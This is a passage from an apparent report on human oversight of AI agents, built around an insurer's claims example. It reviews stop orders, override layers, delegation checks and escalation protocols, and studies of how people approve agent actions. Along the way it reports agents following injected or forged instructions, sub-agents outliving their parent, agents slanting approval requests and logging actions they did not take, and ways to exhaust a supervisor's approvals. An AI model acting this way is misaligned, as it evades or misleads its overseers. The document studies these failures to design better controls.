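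People often press the stop button because they don't understand what the agents are doing, and in that case they don't know *h*. The insurer can make part of the decision in advance by listing the few steps, such as completing a booking, that an agent may finish after a stop. The stop would immediately block every other action that reaches the outside world. The supervisor would still need a second stop with no exceptions, in case the booking agent is causing the harm.

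False stop orders can do damage too. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the instructions of a stranger, who had only changed their display name to match the owner's. The insurer's system should therefore verify who gave a stop order before acting on it.

Even a genuine stop order leaves things to clear up, because the halted system may have scheduled tasks and sent instructions that others are still carrying out. Joshi lists some problems that are easy to miss. If an approval request stays on the screen after a stop, a late click on "allow" can still run the step. A marker meant to help the software recover from a crash may cause it to restart work that someone deliberately stopped. Sub-agents may also keep running after the agent that created them has ended.

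The EU AI Act requires that a system halt "in a safe state" but, as Perez notes, does not define that state. For the burst pipe, the insurer could define it as a list of conditions that a clerk can check: no payment is queued, every outside action has a recorded outcome or is marked as unknown, no approval request is open, and the customer knows whether a plumber is coming.

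## How to build override as a layer outside the agents

To confirm that a stopped claim is in a safe state, a clerk needs a record of which agents were working on it, who had authorised them and what they had already sent. An override layer keeps that record and passes human decisions to every agent on the task. SoundGate does part of this work by holding actions that are about to leave the system, but a full layer starts earlier, when an agent joins.

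### Why the layer sits outside

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for robots and other agents that act in the physical world. The agent only proposes an action, and a separate layer decides whether the action runs. The paper argues against scattering safety rules through prompts, planning loops and controllers, because nobody can then easily inspect the rules, test them or adapt them to a new setting. The insurer would be scattering its approval rules in a similar way if it wrote them into each agent's instructions or into the program that runs the claims.

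If the insurer wanted to lower its payment limit from 5,000 to 3,000 euros after a run of frauds, developers could change one entry in the separate layer, and the new limit would apply to the next payment. Without that layer, they would have to find the limit in every agent that uses it, including any the insurer bought from another company. The rules also stay the same when developers replace an agent's model.

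This independence leaves the layer with less information about the work. Like auto mode's classifier, it can check whether someone authorised a payment but not whether the figures behind it are right.

### At registration: identity and delegated powers

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives every agent its own identity instead of letting it log in as the person it works for. If the payment agent used the supervisor's login, no one could tell from the bank's records which transfers were hers and which were the agent's, and blocking the agent would lock her out too.

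The agent's powers come from a person, by delegation. Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types, which an insurer could combine:

| Type of delegation | Example in the claims system |
|---|---|
| Full | The orchestrator may do whatever the supervisor may do |
| Scoped | It may work only on household claims |
| Conditional | It may act only from inside the insurer's network |
| Depth-bounded | It may appoint sub-agents, but they may not appoint others |
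| Temporal | Its powers end at 18:00 |
| Group | Two supervisors must agree before it gains the power |

Many systems record such permissions in tokens, including those that use OAuth, the standard that lets one app use another app's data. A token's contents stay fixed once a server has issued it, and an agent that passes work to a sub-agent needs another token nested inside the first. Ibrahim and Li instead store each delegation as a link in a graph of people, agents and files, which the software checks at every request.

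### One delegation, step by step

The supervisor has the right to pay household claims. At 9:00 she delegates this right to the orchestrator until 18:00, with a limit of 5,000 euros per claim. At 14:00 the orchestrator delegates the right to pay the burst-pipe claim to the payment agent, with a limit of 4,000 euros. The layer opens a session, which records that the payment agent is at work, and places the session in the scope of that claim.

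When the agent tries to send the transfer at 14:10, the layer checks three things:

1. The supervisor herself may make this payment.
2. An unbroken chain of delegations leads from her to the payment agent, and every condition along it still holds.
3. The payment agent has an active session in a scope that covers this claim.

| Situation at 14:10 | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | The payment passes |
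| The supervisor lost her own right to pay claims at 13:00 | Check 1 fails |
| The payment order is for 4,500 euros | Check 2 fails |
| Someone has closed the payment agent's session | Check 3 fails |
| The document agent tries to pay, because an invoice contained a hidden instruction | Check 2 fails, since nobody delegated payments to it |

Ibrahim and Li prove a soundness theorem for this arrangement. Whenever the layer permits an agent's action, there is a person who holds that permission herself, a valid chain of delegations from her to the agent, and a valid scope for the agent's work. The theorem holds because the layer keeps the existing entries on the insurer's list of authorised staff unchanged and adds an agent only if it is in scope and reachable by delegation from someone on the list. Agents are a separate category from staff, so none can already be on the list, and any agent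 the layer permits must have met both requirements.

The rule that delegation may never widen authority partly follows from the second check. Every condition on the chain has to hold for the same payment, so the lowest limit applies. If the orchestrator wrote 50,000 euros into its delegation, the supervisor's limit would still block any transfer over 5,000. Scopes that aren't numbers are harder to compare, because software can't tell whether "urgent water damage" is narrower than "household claims" until somebody defines the order. Ibrahim and Li leave that to the policy designer.

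The theorem also concerns authority and nothing else. A transfer of 4,000 euros for a 2,000-euro repair passes all three checks.

### Checking every step, and revoking

Because the layer reads the current graph at every check, a change at 14:07 affects a payment at 14:10. Such frequent checks are practical. Ibrahim and Li tested their overlay on artificial models of a document-sharing system and a messaging system, the largest with about 786,000 links. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, although some were much slower. In the largest models, the average check took about twice as long as without the overlay.

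Revocation works by deleting a link. If the supervisor deletes her 9:00 delegation, the orchestrator and every agent below it lose the powers that came through her but keep any that came through somebody else. Suppose her deputy also delegated household claims to the orchestrator at noon. The theorem needs only one person with a valid chain, so the payment still passes after she revokes her own delegation. Ibrahim and Li's result on revocation guarantees a refusal only once nobody with a valid chain remains. An insurer that wants one supervisor to be able to stop a claim therefore needs a separate "stopped" mark on the claim, which the layer checks before any chain.

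### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

Revoking a permission and ending a running program are separate actions. If the orchestrator crashes or someone shuts it down, the payment agent may keep running as an orphan. In Ibrahim and Li's scheme, the orphan can pass all three checks, because the third covers only the payment agent's own session. The link from the supervisor through the orchestrator stays in the graph until someone deletes it or it expires.

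Short delegations limit the damage an orphaned agent can do. If the payment agent's powers expire after 60 seconds unless the orchestrator renews them, an orphan can act for at most a minute. With 200 claims and five agents on each, the layer would write about 17 renewals a second. Updates in Ibrahim and Li's tests typically took 5 to 9 milliseconds, so this load looks manageable. But a brief fault in the orchestrator would also interrupt legitimate work.

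A stop order that reaches every sub-agent has to follow a certain sequence:

1. The layer marks the claim as stopped and refuses new actions and new delegations on it.
2. It deletes the existing delegations and closes the sessions.
3. It ends the program of every agent registered under the claim, including those the orchestrator created along the way.
4. It reports "stopped" only when each program has confirmed that it has ended, and names any that has not.

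If the third step came first, the orchestrator could create another sub-agent while the order was still on its way.

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) addresses a related failure, "ghost execution", in which an agent keeps working under a valid permission after its mission has ended. The document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. It is not an adopted standard, and it expires in March 2027. Under its rules, a controller outside the agents must revoke a terminated session's permission everywhere before confirming the termination. But the revocation spreads to the rest of the mission only if that session was the last one active. If the orchestrator and the payment agent have separate sessions, terminating the orchestrator's session would not by itself end the payment agent's. The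 supervisor would have to suspend the whole mission, which freezes any session still at work until a person decides how to close it.

None of this extends to another company's agents. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation has unilateral control only where it governs every agent in the system. If a repair firm's agents have joined the claim, the insurer can withdraw the powers it gave them, but it can only ask the firm to stop them. Sato lists how to pass a freeze from one organisation to another as an unsolved problem.

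### Escalation to a person

An escalation stops the work and refers the decision to a named person. Sato defines ten triggers, including a policy that requires a human decision, a report from the agent that it is unsure, evidence of serious harm or a legal violation, a conflict between two countries' laws, and a budget that is running out. The controller must escalate for harm, legal violations and budgets without waiting for the agent to express doubt.

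None of the ten triggers covers a person deciding, unprompted, to step in. When the customer calls at 14:06 about her landlord's insurer, no request is waiting for the supervisor's answer. The supervisor would have to suspend the mission, or the insurer running the system would have to add its own trigger, which Sato allows.

When a trigger fires, the task moves from "inactive" to "pending". Agents may still read the file and plan, but the controller rejects every change to the object under review, even one that policy permits. If the insurer defines the whole claim as one object and routes its emails through the controller, the letters agent can't promise the money while the supervisor is deciding on the payment. If the insurer defines the payment and the letter as separate objects, each has its own state, and the leak that Khan found could recur.

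The controller notifies people in a fixed order that the agents can't see. If a message isn't delivered, the controller notifies the next person at once. If the message is delivered but the person doesn't answer in time, the controller must notify the next person within 30 seconds. With three people and ten minutes each, the claim waits at most 31 minutes before the list runs out. Each person may postpone the decision once, for up to another ten minutes, which raises the maximum to 61 minutes. An insurer that empties its payment queue every five minutes would have to hold the payment for much longer than usual.

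### If nobody answers

The insurer has to choose the outcome in advance, since by definition nobody is there to choose it at the time.

| Default | What happens to the 4,000 euros | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The layer cancels the transfer, and someone has to request it again | Nobody notices the refusal and the customer is never paid |
| Wait | The transfer stays on hold | Requests pile up, and a late approval may rest on old facts |
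| Proceed | The transfer goes out | An absent supervisor has the same effect as a consenting one |

Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and *D* the cost of holding up a right one. Proceeding is cheaper than waiting when

*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *D*.

With a 5% chance of error, letting the payment through has an expected cost of 200 euros (0.05 × 4,000). If a day's delay costs the customer 20 euros, waiting has an expected cost of 19 (0.95 × 20), so the payment should wait. With the same chance of error, a plumber should go to a flooded kitchen without waiting. A needless visit might cost 150 euros and a missed one 1,000, so the expected costs are 7.50 euros for proceeding and 950 for waiting. The chance of error is probably higher than 5% in both cases, because only requests that set off a warning reach a person.

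Under Sato's rules, if the last person on the list doesn't answer, the controller may only suspend or terminate the task, and it suspends by default. An earlier timeout can trigger automatic approval, but never for actions that the organisation has classed as high-value or that a policy has sent to a person. The plumber's visit would need a rule that lets it go ahead without escalation.

Parts of the draft are still unsettled. Version 5 had placeholders instead of the rules on decisions and timeouts, and Sato restored the rules in version 6. The draft reports no trial of the mechanism.

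### Five modes of human authority

A layer can give people different powers over different actions without changing the agents. Qin and colleagues provide five modes: approval before an action runs, approval only in high-risk situations, interruption at any time, takeover, and review afterwards.

The mode depends on the setting as well as the action. A robot arm might grasp objects freely in a simulation but need approval in a room with people. Similarly, the insurer could let the payment agent run freely against a dummy bank but require approval when it uses the real one.

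Qin and colleagues tested the approval mode in a simulation of a robot arm on a moving base. The layer blocked every riskier action that lacked approval, and without the override component every such action went ahead. However, the software drew the approvals at random and no person took part. The result confirms that the gate enforces an approval requirement, largely as programmed. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a study of real human decisions is still to come.

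Interruption depends on someone or something noticing trouble, and the layer did less well at this in the same simulation. It detected 61% of the violations that arose while an action was running, but only 25% of cases in which a person came too close to the robot, mostly because the simulated proximity monitor was switched on in just one of the four settings. Even the 61% is weak evidence about real robots, because Qin and colleagues set the chance of detection themselves, at an average of 60%. They also tested one agent at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a layer would work with five.

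### A switch, a stop and an emergency stop

The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* worked under three easily confused controls that each halt something, in addition to the one-time approval of each campaign. The laboratory needs all three because a background program starts a new turn for the agent whenever a result arrives.

| Control | What it halts | What can still happen |
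|---|---|---|
| Execution switch | The agent's next submission to the instrument | The agent reads results and asks the researcher for permission |
| Stop | The agent's current turn | The next result starts a new turn, and the agent may submit again |
| Emergency stop | All new submissions and automatic new turns, until a person releases it | The laboratory's own controls govern a measurement already under way |

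The switch worked when the agent tried to submit a sample before the researcher had enabled execution. The software refused, and the agent posted a request in the shared project room instead. The checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, mostly for practical reasons such as a full queue or a duplicate request. Nobody used the stop or the emergency stop during the campaign, so there is no evidence yet of how they behave on a live instrument. At one point the researcher sent no message for almost eight and a half hours while the agent submitted 13 samples, so a stop button needs an accompanying alarm for such periods.

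### At output release: withholding and recall

When the claim is finished, the layer holds the payment order and the letter until someone with authority releases them. It then must check that the approval belongs to this payment. In Sato's scheme, the supervisor's digital signature covers the request number and her decision, but not the amount or the account. Those are in the request, which the controller signs separately. The payment system should check both signatures together, because the supervisor's alone proves only that she approved a request with that number. The controller also refuses a second decision on a closed request, so nobody can reopen it with an old approval.

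An approval with conditions can include an expiry time, but this only limits when an action may start. A transfer that begins one second before the deadline may finish after it, so the supervisor can't rely on the expiry time to stop a payment already in progress.

Recall starts once the output has left, and it relies on compensating steps listed in advance. Qin and colleagues record these steps in each tool's description when the tool is registered. For the robot's grasping tool, the steps are to release the object and draw back. For the letter, they could be to withdraw it from the customer's online account, if the insurer posts letters there, and send a correction. Some actions may have to be listed as having no recall. In the robot simulation, rollback succeeded in 53% of cases, partly because some actions had nothing to reverse and some reversals failed.

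### Who can overrule the supervisor

Sato ranks written policy above the supervisor's approval. If the supervisor approves a payment of 6,000 euros and the policy limit is 5,000, the controller still refuses it. This protects the insurer from a hurried or dishonest approval, but it shifts final authority to whoever can change the limit.

The laboratory example shows how informally that power can be used. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the database, without going through the approval step. The reason was harmless, but in an insurer's system the same route would let a database administrator raise a limit from 5,000 euros to 50,000 without the supervisor's knowledge. Administrators need the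 same checks as supervisors, and the layer needs a proper way to amend limits so that people have no reason to bypass the approval step.

Supervisors can also disagree. Under Sato's rules, anyone on the list may decide, and the first valid decision closes the request. If the deputy approves the transfer at 14:08 and the supervisor tries to reject it at 14:09, the controller blocks the rejection. It would be safer to let any listed person stop a payment until the commit point and to require a second person to restart it. A mistaken stop would then cause some delay, but one careless approval couldn't undo a colleague's warning.

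### How the layer itself can fail

The layer enforces whatever its records contain, and Ibrahim and Li's theorem takes the delegation graph as given. An intruder who can write a false link from the supervisor to a rogue agent can therefore give that agent authority that passes every check. The component that writes to the graph needs at least as much protection as the bank connection.

A layer that checks every action can still approve the wrong ones. Qin and colleagues prove that in their design no request can reach the robot without passing the checks. Yet in their simulation the layer let through 17 of 507 unauthorised actions, because its rules didn't account for some part of the context, such as the setting in which the robot was working.

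An attacker could also use the safeguards to disrupt the insurer's work. Each escalation freezes a claim, so an agent that has read a malicious document might hold up work by repeatedly asking for help. Sato requires a cap on such requests. The draft also has the controller block a person's approvals, for 30 minutes by default, if she seems to be approving without reading. A flood of trivial requests could therefore leave the supervisor blocked when a real one arrives. Sato has the controller raise an alarm instead of blocking approvals if more than 40% of the requests that would have triggered the block came from one agent session in the previous 15 minutes. An attacker could stay under that threshold by spreading requests across three sessions.

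The agents supply part of the text in each request, so they can influence the supervisor who reads it. Sato requires neutral wording and has the controller replace slanted descriptions of the supervisor's options with its own. This relies on a classifier, and Sato concedes more generally that software isn't guaranteed to detect an agent's attempt to hide information from the people in charge.

Finally, the layer can go down, just as SoundGate can, so the supervisor needs a way to halt the agents without going through the layer, such as asking the bank to block the payment agent's access. The insurer should rehearse both routes on a test claim, with one sub-agent left running after its orchestrator has stopped.

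## How well people judge the actions they are asked to approve

An override layer can hold the 4,000-euro payment until the supervisor decides, but it does not help if she approves a payment she should have refused. Researchers have begun to measure how often people make that mistake. In one experiment people approved most of the dangerous actions, and in another they blocked more than half of the unwanted actions.

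### Anthropic's test of people against a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier takes over most approvals. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers.

A research vendor hired the testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm. The classifier judged the same commands.

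| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic gives the totals blocked and the two counts of disagreement, and the other numbers follow from them. If a person and the classifier had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so a second check by someone who behaved like these testers would add almost nothing.

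The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce a drop like this, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

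Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. On the same page, it announces a product change, promises longer autonomous work and reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It does not define "clearly dangerous" any further, so outsiders can't judge how hard the commands were to recognise. It also gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment (the rate was 0.4% in the launch tests), and a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have paid less attention than someone whose own database was at risk.

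Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users had largely chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

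### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code users now approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93%. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many people click without reading, but it is still possible that most requests deserve approval. Suppose two supervisors each receive 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful:

| | Careful supervisor | Inattentive supervisor |
|---|---|---|
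| Harmful requests refused | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 of 990 | 29 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Both supervisors approve 97% of requests, but the inattentive one lets nine harmful actions through. Harmful requests may well be this rare. Cursor, which sells a rival coding agent, reports that its automated reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it examines, which exclude many routine commands that fixed rules have already allowed.

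The rejection rate for plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they do not approve everything by reflex. But a plan gives them more to disagree with. Someone may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, while few people would object to running a standard test.

Better evidence of fatigue comes from what people do to avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, but 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Saving attention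 for requests that look risky is sensible if the dangerous ones do look risky. The transfer for the burst pipe looks routine, although the 4,000 euros may count the same repair twice.

### Why people did better in another experiment

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these actions and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

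That is more than four times the detection rate in Anthropic's test, for several possible reasons. There were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. More than a third of the actions deserved refusal, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. The two studies also counted different things. An action that nobody requested can still be welcome. For example, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Averaging the results into a general human detection rate would therefore be a mistake.

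For a second group, a model screened the actions first and showed participants only ten, including all seven that went too far. Participants in this group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so fewer and better-chosen prompts did not improve their decisions. Neither group saw many prompts, so there may have been little fatigue for the screening to reduce.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. This group blocked about 40% of the seven actions. Yan added participants to the group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Even so, writing rules in advance may just postpone the decision, and an insurer that relied on such rules would still need someone to judge the payment at 14:10.

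### Judging finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people judge a complete result better than a single action, as supporters of final review might hope. In the study, 36 people each used a coding agent for six Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the visible checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

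People found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks they got wrong, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking a supervisor whether she is sure would be a poor safeguard. Time spent was a better guide than confidence. People averaged 10.8 minutes when they solved the problem and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, although spotting a fault also creates extra work.

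The earlier calculation for final review assumed a reviewer who notices 80% of errors. If the reviewer notices only 39%, about 24 of the 40 errors would get through instead of 8, even if all four irreversible actions in each task were held back for review.

A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. Participants fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task the agent had plainly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one faultless task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it may overstate how quickly people become less careful.

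Programming skill was associated with better results. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. An insurer choosing a reviewer should therefore value knowledge of plumbing costs over long experience approving requests.

Developers who review an agent's finished code carefully do not appear to be more careful when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a secret file, without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically reliable. Developers who knew of security incidents involving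 agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%), so warnings alone may not make people careful.

### What experienced users do differently

The Claude Code usage figures mentioned at the start come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions. With experience, full automatic approval rose from about 20% to over 40% of sessions, and interruptions from 5% to around 9% of turns. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

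Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed their strategy from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. A less favourable reading is that they have come to trust the agent more than it deserves, and that the extra interruptions do not make up for the checks they gave up.

A change in approval mode could by itself raise the number of interruptions, because people who approve every step seldom need to interrupt. Suppose that users at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in automatic ones, and that sessions are equally long. Then the overall rates are

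- new users: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%
- experienced users: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%.

Interruptions would nearly double without anyone becoming a better supervisor. Such a wide gap between the modes seems unlikely, though, so this probably explains only part of the rise. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users made 32% of them to add technical context or a correction, and 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

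Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers compensate for giving agents more autonomy. Those who gave agents more freedom tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they did not use more safeguards. When developers intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

Each reading is therefore probably right about a different kind of error. Experienced users may be good at noticing when the work is going in the wrong direction, but there is little evidence that experience makes them better at catching a single dangerous action in work that otherwise looks fine. In the insurance example, the supervisor would soon notice if the agents were processing the wrong claim, but could easily miss a changed account number.

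### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi: oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this problem gets worse with time because overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. Applied to the insurer, their argument runs as follows:

1. The agents assess the claims, so the supervisor gets less practice at assessing them herself.
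2. She has to follow more steps than she can take in, and most need no correction. She starts to rely on shortcuts, such as approving any file that is well written.
3. Her knowledge of repair costs fades, and she loses track of what the agents are doing.
4. When an unusual claim arrives, she is badly prepared for the one decision that needs her.
5. If developers train the agents on her approvals, the agents may learn to write files that are easy to approve instead of files that are right.

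The first four steps go back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As Mitchell and colleagues describe it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline, which leaves the operator least ready to step in when it matters most. The fifth step is new, because the machines Bainbridge wrote about did not learn from their operators' approvals.

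Researchers have measured only parts of this on agents. The drop in detection during Anthropic's sessions supports the claim about attention, as do the practitioners' reports that they became less careful. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) also found developers taking a shortcut by treating test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct.

Most of the evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from other settings, including research on older automation, students who rely on chatbots, and an early study of brain connectivity in people writing essays with language models. Salerno and colleagues cite a more relevant experiment, in which students using coding agents completed more of their first tasks but understood the code less well. Results from students who are still learning a skill may not apply to experts who supervise. Mitchell and colleagues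 present the training loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it in a working system.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, arguing that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of a plan while an agent carries it out. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but people may still adapt. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, and their success with hidden faults rose from 10 of 36 tasks to 18 of 35. Practice or a better idea of what the study was about may explain some of the improvement. Unlike these participants, a claims supervisor seldom learns which of the payments she approved were wrong.

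### Remedies and how well they have worked

Mitchell and colleagues suggest making some approvals harder. The supervisor could read the plumber's documents and write down her own estimate before the screen shows the agents' figure of 4,000 euros. If she wrote 2,000 euros, the difference would expose the double-counted bill. This would add time to every claim, so the insurer would probably reserve it for large ones.

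They also recommend interfaces that help the supervisor regain an understanding of the work, for example by grouping related actions and showing all their changes together. Breaks and rotation between tasks would limit fatigue, and settling some claims without agents would keep her skills in use.

The paper collects these ideas from other research and does not test them. Its sources on rotation include a 1996 study of how people monitor automated systems, which is useful background but doesn't show that rotation works for people supervising language-model agents. The paper also mentions early evidence that users may dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI, so an insurer's staff may try to avoid them.

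*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that lists what a task requires and what the agent has assumed. The 12 participants found errors faster than with the existing display, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but an insurer that introduced such a display because it made reviews faster might not notice that its supervisors had become overconfident.

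The insurer could test this by planting a claim with a known mistake in the queue, with the payment disabled, and seeing whether the supervisor catches it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a miss could trigger a break, rotation or retraining. But a few planted errors are weak evidence of one person's ability. Someone who catches half of all errors has about a 5% chance of catching at least eight out of ten. The insurer would learn more by combining results across its staff. This would also reduce the risk, raised in the paper, that managers use the data to rate individual employees.

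### What an approver should be shown

The agents write much of what the supervisor reads, and their account may be wrong. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent logged that it had put three items in an online shopping basket. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two items. In a later study, people who accepted wrong answers often justified them by pointing out that the agent had followed a reasonable process. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of practitioners had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

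This problem led Anthropic to withhold the agent's explanations from its classifier. A person usually needs some explanation, but should be able to check it against records the agent did not write. If the document agent reports "documented loss: 4,000 euros, two invoices", the supervisor has no reason to object, but she can easily spot the mistake if she can open the two documents and see that they describe the same repair.

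Supervisors need to see more than the exact command, because it may not reveal what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with coding agents and found 31 in which the approval prompt gave users too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but can authorise any code inside the script. A better prompt would list the files the script will change. Similarly, a supervisor learns much less from "run payment job 217" than from the amount, the recipient and the deadline for cancelling.

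For the burst pipe, the screen could show:

| What the supervisor sees | Where it comes from | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and account number, as the bank will receive them | The payment system | A summary that differs from the actual order |
| The estimate and invoice side by side | The customer's original files | One repair counted twice |
| The latest change to the account number | The customer database | A changed account number |
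| Checks that the agents skipped or could not complete | The override layer's log | A missing identity check |
| Assumptions the agents made | The agents, with links to the evidence | A policy condition read too generously |

The last row is the hardest to fill, because agents don't report every choice they make. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring software can find important choices that an agent left out of its report and point to the evidence for them. Such software could alert the supervisor that the document agent had treated an estimate as a bill and show her the page, but she would still have to judge whether the software was right.

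Reviewers can also be given too much evidence. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, participants found the full record of the agent's steps long and repetitive, and missed small errors in it. When the researchers compared three kinds of summary, people found the most errors with one that set out the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. The supervisor probably needs to see the invoice and the policy condition more than an account of how five agents handled the claim.

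Records from different databases can also repeat one agent's mistake, as happened with the double-counted bill. The supervisor should therefore be able to see where each figure first entered the system. If a claim is large or unusual, she may have to call the plumber to check it.

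## How many agents one person can supervise

While the supervisor calls a plumber to check one figure, the agents working on other claims either wait for her or continue without her. The number of agents she can supervise depends on how often they need her and how long each answer takes.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers met this problem when they tried to let one person run several robots. They call the number of robots a person can manage the fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed as one measure of how much attention robots demand. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long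 the person then needs to bring it back to its best. The formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose an agent can work for 20 minutes (its neglect time) before it needs the supervisor, who then spends four minutes on it (the interaction time). During those 20 minutes she can deal with five other agents, so the limit is six. Either doubling the neglect time to 40 minutes or halving the interaction time to two would raise the limit to eleven.

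The supervisor can handle at most six agents. Each agent sends her a request every 24 minutes, so six agents send 15 an hour. At four minutes each, these requests fill the whole hour, so the schedule works only if each one arrives just as she finishes the one before.

The formula also assumes that the agents are identical and independent, but agents working on an insurance claim are neither. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with the others. Suppose the insurer's queue sends transfers to the bank every five minutes, so the supervisor can ignore the payment agent for only that long. Helping the other four agents on the claim takes 16 minutes, so she cannot supervise even these five agents.

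The formula makes more sense when applied to whole claims. If a claim can run for 20 minutes before it needs her attention, she can supervise six claims, which adds up to 30 agents at five per claim. One researcher supervised dozens of agents in the Fermat project, partly because a proof checker did most of the checking. The number of requests that reach a person is therefore a better measure of workload than the number of agents.

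### Why people manage fewer

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, measured how many robots people kept busy. Eight people each raced to find targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available. On average they kept 1.5 of the simplest robots active, and 5.1 of the robots that could plan a short route. The average for the route-planning robots rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles and fell to 4.0 on a smaller display that people had to scroll. The number of robots one person can handle therefore depends on the task and the screen.

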